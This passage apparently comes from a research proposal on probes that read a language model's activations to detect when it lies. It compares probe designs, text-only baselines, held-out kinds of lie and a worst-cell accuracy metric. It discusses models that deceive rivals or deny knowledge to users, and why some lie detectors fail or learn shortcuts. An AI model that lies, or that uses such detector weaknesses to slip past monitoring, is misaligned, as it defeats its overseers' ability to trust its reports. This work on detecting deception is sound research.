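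Before fitting a probe, researchers should check that the model lies both when it believes a claim is true and when it believes it is false. In Jayabahu's game, some models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth. These models lied to rivals about half the time, which could be mistaken for partial deception. Calculating the lie rate separately for each belief reveals the problem.

Let x be the activation at the end of the user's question, in the same conversation as the lie, and y the activation at the end of the model's turn. The test would compare these methods:

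- a linear probe on y
- a quadratic probe on y
- a linear probe on [x; y], as a control
- a belief probe on x, with the assertion from the text
- separate linear readings of x and y, multiplied
- a two-map distance probe on the pair
- a bilinear probe on the pair, starting at rank 1

All the methods should get the same training replies and the same number of settings to try. Methods that read belief and assertion separately use a label for each, which contain more information than a single mismatch label, so the results should state which labels each method used.

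Three baselines need no activations: the neutral question, the yes/no margin and a classifier on the reply's text. The text classifier may be the hardest to beat. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten surface features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model.

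The test set should contain topics and reasons for lying that are absent from the training set. One could train on lies that follow instructions or rewards, test on lies from role-play or user pressure, and then rotate which groups are held out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does part of this by scoring each fitted lie detector on three further kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful intent. But only one of its four language models had data for all three kinds, so a new test should collect every kind from every model.

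How the model learns the fact should also vary. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on prompts that stated the secret bit fell to an AUROC of 0.282 on one model when it had to work the bit out. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

The main score should be worst-cell accuracy, the lowest of the four cells' accuracies, with the cut-off fixed on the kinds of lie used in training. If the noise is the same in every cell, a weighted sum can get at most 50% on its worst cell, by the same argument that limits its average accuracy to 75%. An accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 100 test replies per cell and about 4 points with 400, so 400 per cell is a reasonable minimum.

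The possible states of the network predict different worst-cell accuracies:

| What the network holds | Linear on y | Quadratic on y | Belief probe plus text | Bilinear on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison, by the end of the reply | high | high | high if x holds the belief | high |
| Both terms in y, but no comparison | at most 50% | high | high if x holds the belief | high if x holds the belief |
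| The belief in x only | at most 50% | at most 50% | high | high |
| No readable belief in either vector | at most 50% | at most 50% | at most 50% | at most 50% |

If the training data are the real problem, every method will instead do well on familiar lies and badly on new ones.

For short factual answers, the first row seems most likely, because the best linear probe of von Klinski and colleagues already did well when both replies followed the same prompt. The other rows are more plausible for unfinished sentences and for models deep in a role. A clear advantage for the bilinear probe over a belief probe plus text would be surprising on yes/no answers, because the text already shows exactly what the model asserted. Such a result would mean either that the belief probe had missed features the bilinear probe found, or that the bilinear probe had learned a shortcut. Testing both probes on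 lies told for a different reason should distinguish these explanations, since only a shortcut should stop working.
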